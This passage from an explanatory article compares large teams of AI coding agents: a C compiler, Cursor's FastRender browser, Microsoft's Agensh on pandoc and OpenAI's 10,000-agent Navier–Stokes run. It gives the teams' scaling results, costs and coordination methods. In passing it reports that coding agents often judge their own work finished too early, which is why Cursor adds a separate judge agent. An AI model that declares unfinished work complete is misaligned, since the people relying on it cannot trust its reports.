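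The finished compiler still depended on GCC. Linux on ordinary PC processors starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for this stage. The demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn compiled pieces into a finished program, because the agents' own were unreliable. Programs built with the agents' compiler run more slowly than those GCC builds with all optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed, since repairs often broke something else.

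According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM and the Swift language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. He concluded, among other things, that design becomes more important as AI automates the writing of code. A C compiler is a favorable case in this respect because textbooks have described how to design one for decades.

Carlini reports no run with one agent. A single agent running the same sessions one after another would have needed up to 32 weeks, or less if it avoided the duplicated work and merge conflicts. The team therefore almost certainly saved months, but it may not have produced a better compiler than one agent would have, given that extra time.

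The choice of model mattered. Carlini had given the same task to earlier Claude 4 models, and the first ones could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't build any large real program.

### Why Cursor gave up on equal agents

Cursor ran larger teams than Carlini did. Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working on one project at the same time, writing over a million lines of code and using trillions of tokens. The best-known result is FastRender, a web browser. Cursor's later *Towards self-driving codebases* puts the number of agents in the thousands and explains that Cursor first gave the browser to a single agent, but the task was too large for it.

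Cursor's first teams had no lead either, because a fixed plan seemed too rigid for a large project. Equal agents shared a set of files and decided among themselves who would do what. ZenML, a software company that summarized the experiments, gives two reasons this failed. Agents had to lock parts of the work before changing them, and the locks became a bottleneck. The agents also avoided risk. An agent that chooses its own work can keep making small, safe changes and leave the hard parts to the others, which may do the same.

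Cursor then separated planning from writing code. Planners study the project and create tasks, and workers carry them out without having to think about the whole program. Willison (2026) explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is finished. This takes the decision away from the agents that wrote the code, which often stop too early.

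One planner can't supervise hundreds of workers, so in the later design a root planner hands parts of the project to subplanners. If each planner manages ten agents, a root planner with two layers of subplanners can direct 1,000 workers. But a misunderstanding near the top can spread to every agent below it.

Reactions to the browser were mostly about its scale. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor's researchers wanted to know whether agents could work for days without drifting from the task, and concluded "mostly yes". Willison had recently predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. Line count is a poor measure of a browser, however, because duplicated code makes a program longer without making it do more, and Carlini's agents often duplicated existing functions.

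The browser also used many tokens per line of code. Even one trillion tokens for a million lines would be a million per line, compared with about 21,000 for the compiler. The comparison is rough, because Cursor's total may cover more than the browser and the two projects may differ in how they count text sent to the model more than once.

ZenML also lists a three-week migration to React, a toolkit for building web pages, that added 266,000 lines and deleted 193,000. A migration is easier to check than a new browser, since the old version shows what the new one should do. At 500 changed lines an hour, one person would still need about 920 hours, or 23 working weeks, to review it.

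Cursor's later reconstruction of SQLite compared one team with another, so it doesn't help in deciding whether to use a team at all.

### A thousand agents without a lead

Equal agents did much better in Agensh, the Microsoft system that Zhan and colleagues tested on ProgramBench's five hardest tasks. Every agent gets the same instructions, except for its number. The agent looks for something the team hasn't built yet, announces that it will build it, and writes the code in its own copy of the project. Then it compares the result with the reference program, merges its work and looks for more to do.

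Agents post what they learn on a shared board. A note might describe how the reference program behaves, or record an explanation that turned out to be wrong so that other agents don't spend time on it. If two agents choose the same task, they decide which of them will do it by direct message, which the other agent receives while it is still working.

An announcement on the board doesn't lock anything, so agents waste some work when they overlap, but none of them has to wait. This may be why Agensh avoided the bottleneck that Cursor hit, although Agensh's agents also ran a newer model. Carlini's equal agents did use locks, but there were only 16 agents and each lock covered one small task. So equal standing alone doesn't seem to explain Cursor's failure.

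Zhan and colleagues ran their largest team, 1,024 agents, only on pandoc, whose original has about 104,000 lines. The last column of the table gives the agents' combined working time, estimated from when the harness started each one. The harness started one agent every 30 seconds for the first hour and one every 3 seconds after that, so the last of the 1,024 joined after about an hour and 45 minutes.

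| Agents on pandoc | Hidden tests passed after 6 hours | Combined working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | 6 hours |
| 128 | 50.9% | About 700 hours |
| 1,024 | 55.1% | About 4,800 hours |

Each doubling of the team added 2.4 points on average up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. The last 4.1 points took about six times as much working time as all the earlier points combined. Two runs of the same setup can also differ by that many points, and Zhan and colleagues give only one result for each team size.

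The larger teams were also faster. The 128-agent team had passed 30% of pandoc's tests within half an hour, when only about 60 of its agents had started. The single agent was still below 30% after two hours, though it reached it before the run ended. The team was therefore at least four times as fast, but it used between two and eight times as much total working time. That could be worthwhile for somebody facing a deadline.

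If Carlini's 16 agents ran around the clock for two weeks, they worked a combined total of about 5,400 hours, not much more than the 1,024 agents on pandoc. The C compiler passed 99% of most test suites, while the copy of pandoc passed 55% of its hidden tests. Carlini's agents could run their tests throughout, and Carlini kept improving those tests, whereas the agents on pandoc never saw the hidden tests. The programs and models also differed, so the gap has no single explanation.

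If each agent in a team of 1,024 posts one note to all the others, the harness has to deliver more than a million copies, compared with 56 for a team of eight. Agensh limits most notes to 100 characters, or roughly 25 tokens, but one note from every other agent would still fill about a tenth of the 272,000 tokens that an agent could take in at once.

The agents developed new ways of working as the teams grew. An eight-agent team rebuilding gromacs, which simulates molecules, agreed on a common interface before writing separate modules. In the 32-agent team working on PHP, several agents had approved a change when another found an input that broke it. Those who had approved it withdrew their approval until the author fixed the problem.

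Larger teams needed more organization to merge their code. When 128 agents worked on pandoc, two of them agreed that the agent that wrote a change would update and test it, and a colleague would then check and merge it. Other agents copied the procedure. After some failures, agents changed it so that the colleague also did the updating and testing. With 1,024 agents, some specialized in merging. An agent with code to merge would contact several of these specialists, hand the code to the first one that answered, and cancel the other requests.

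Zhan and colleagues picked these episodes from the records and didn't measure whether they raised the score. The instructions already required agents to announce, test and merge their work, so the agents invented only part of this organization. The study compares teams of different sizes but none with a lead, so it can't show whether planners would have done better.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

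In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A week later, Noam Brown, who studies multi-agent systems at OpenAI, discussed the result with the podcast host Patel (2026) in *Noam Brown*. Brown sees a team as a way to do more thinking when one agent doesn't have time to do it all in sequence. This approach is less efficient because no agent has the whole context, but Brown considers it very effective when done well. Brown admitted that "we don't have very good science" on teams of this size.

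*OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说* (林, 2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, reports that OpenAI had published measurements for one, four and sixteen agents. On some tests, four agents finished in half the time one agent took, so together they did twice as much work and cost twice as much. Sixteen agents were somewhat less efficient. Brown said the effect depends on the kind of work. Web searches divide extremely well and mathematics fairly well, but 10,000 agents would probably not write a better novel. The parts of a program, like those of a novel, have to fit together, but they are easier to test separately.

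Brown gives the team less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result and the underlying model most of the rest, but this is his impression, not a measurement, and OpenAI never ran one agent alone on the problem. 许, in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, reports almost the same figure from the interview. Brown works on teams of agents, so he has no obvious reason to play them down, but he may have a reason to favor the model, which OpenAI also sells.

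Using a team of agents can save a lot of time even if it deserves only a small share of the credit for the result. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, one agent would have needed about 100 years to do the same amount of work. Even if most of that work was duplicated or useless, one agent would have taken far longer than 88 hours.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly save time rather than solve problems that one agent could never solve, and that their benefit on harder problems falls off very quickly. The pandoc results fit the second claim, since the gains shrank as the team grew. They can't test the first, because under the six-hour limit any gain in speed raises the score. With the same 700 hours (29 days), one agent might eventually reach the 128-agent team's 50.9%, or it might get stuck, as GPT-5.6 Sol did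 on delta after about ten hours.

Nobody has published such a run, and Brown thinks a thorough comparison at 10,000 agents would cost too much. He suggests measuring teams of 64, 128 and 256 agents and working out the trend from those.
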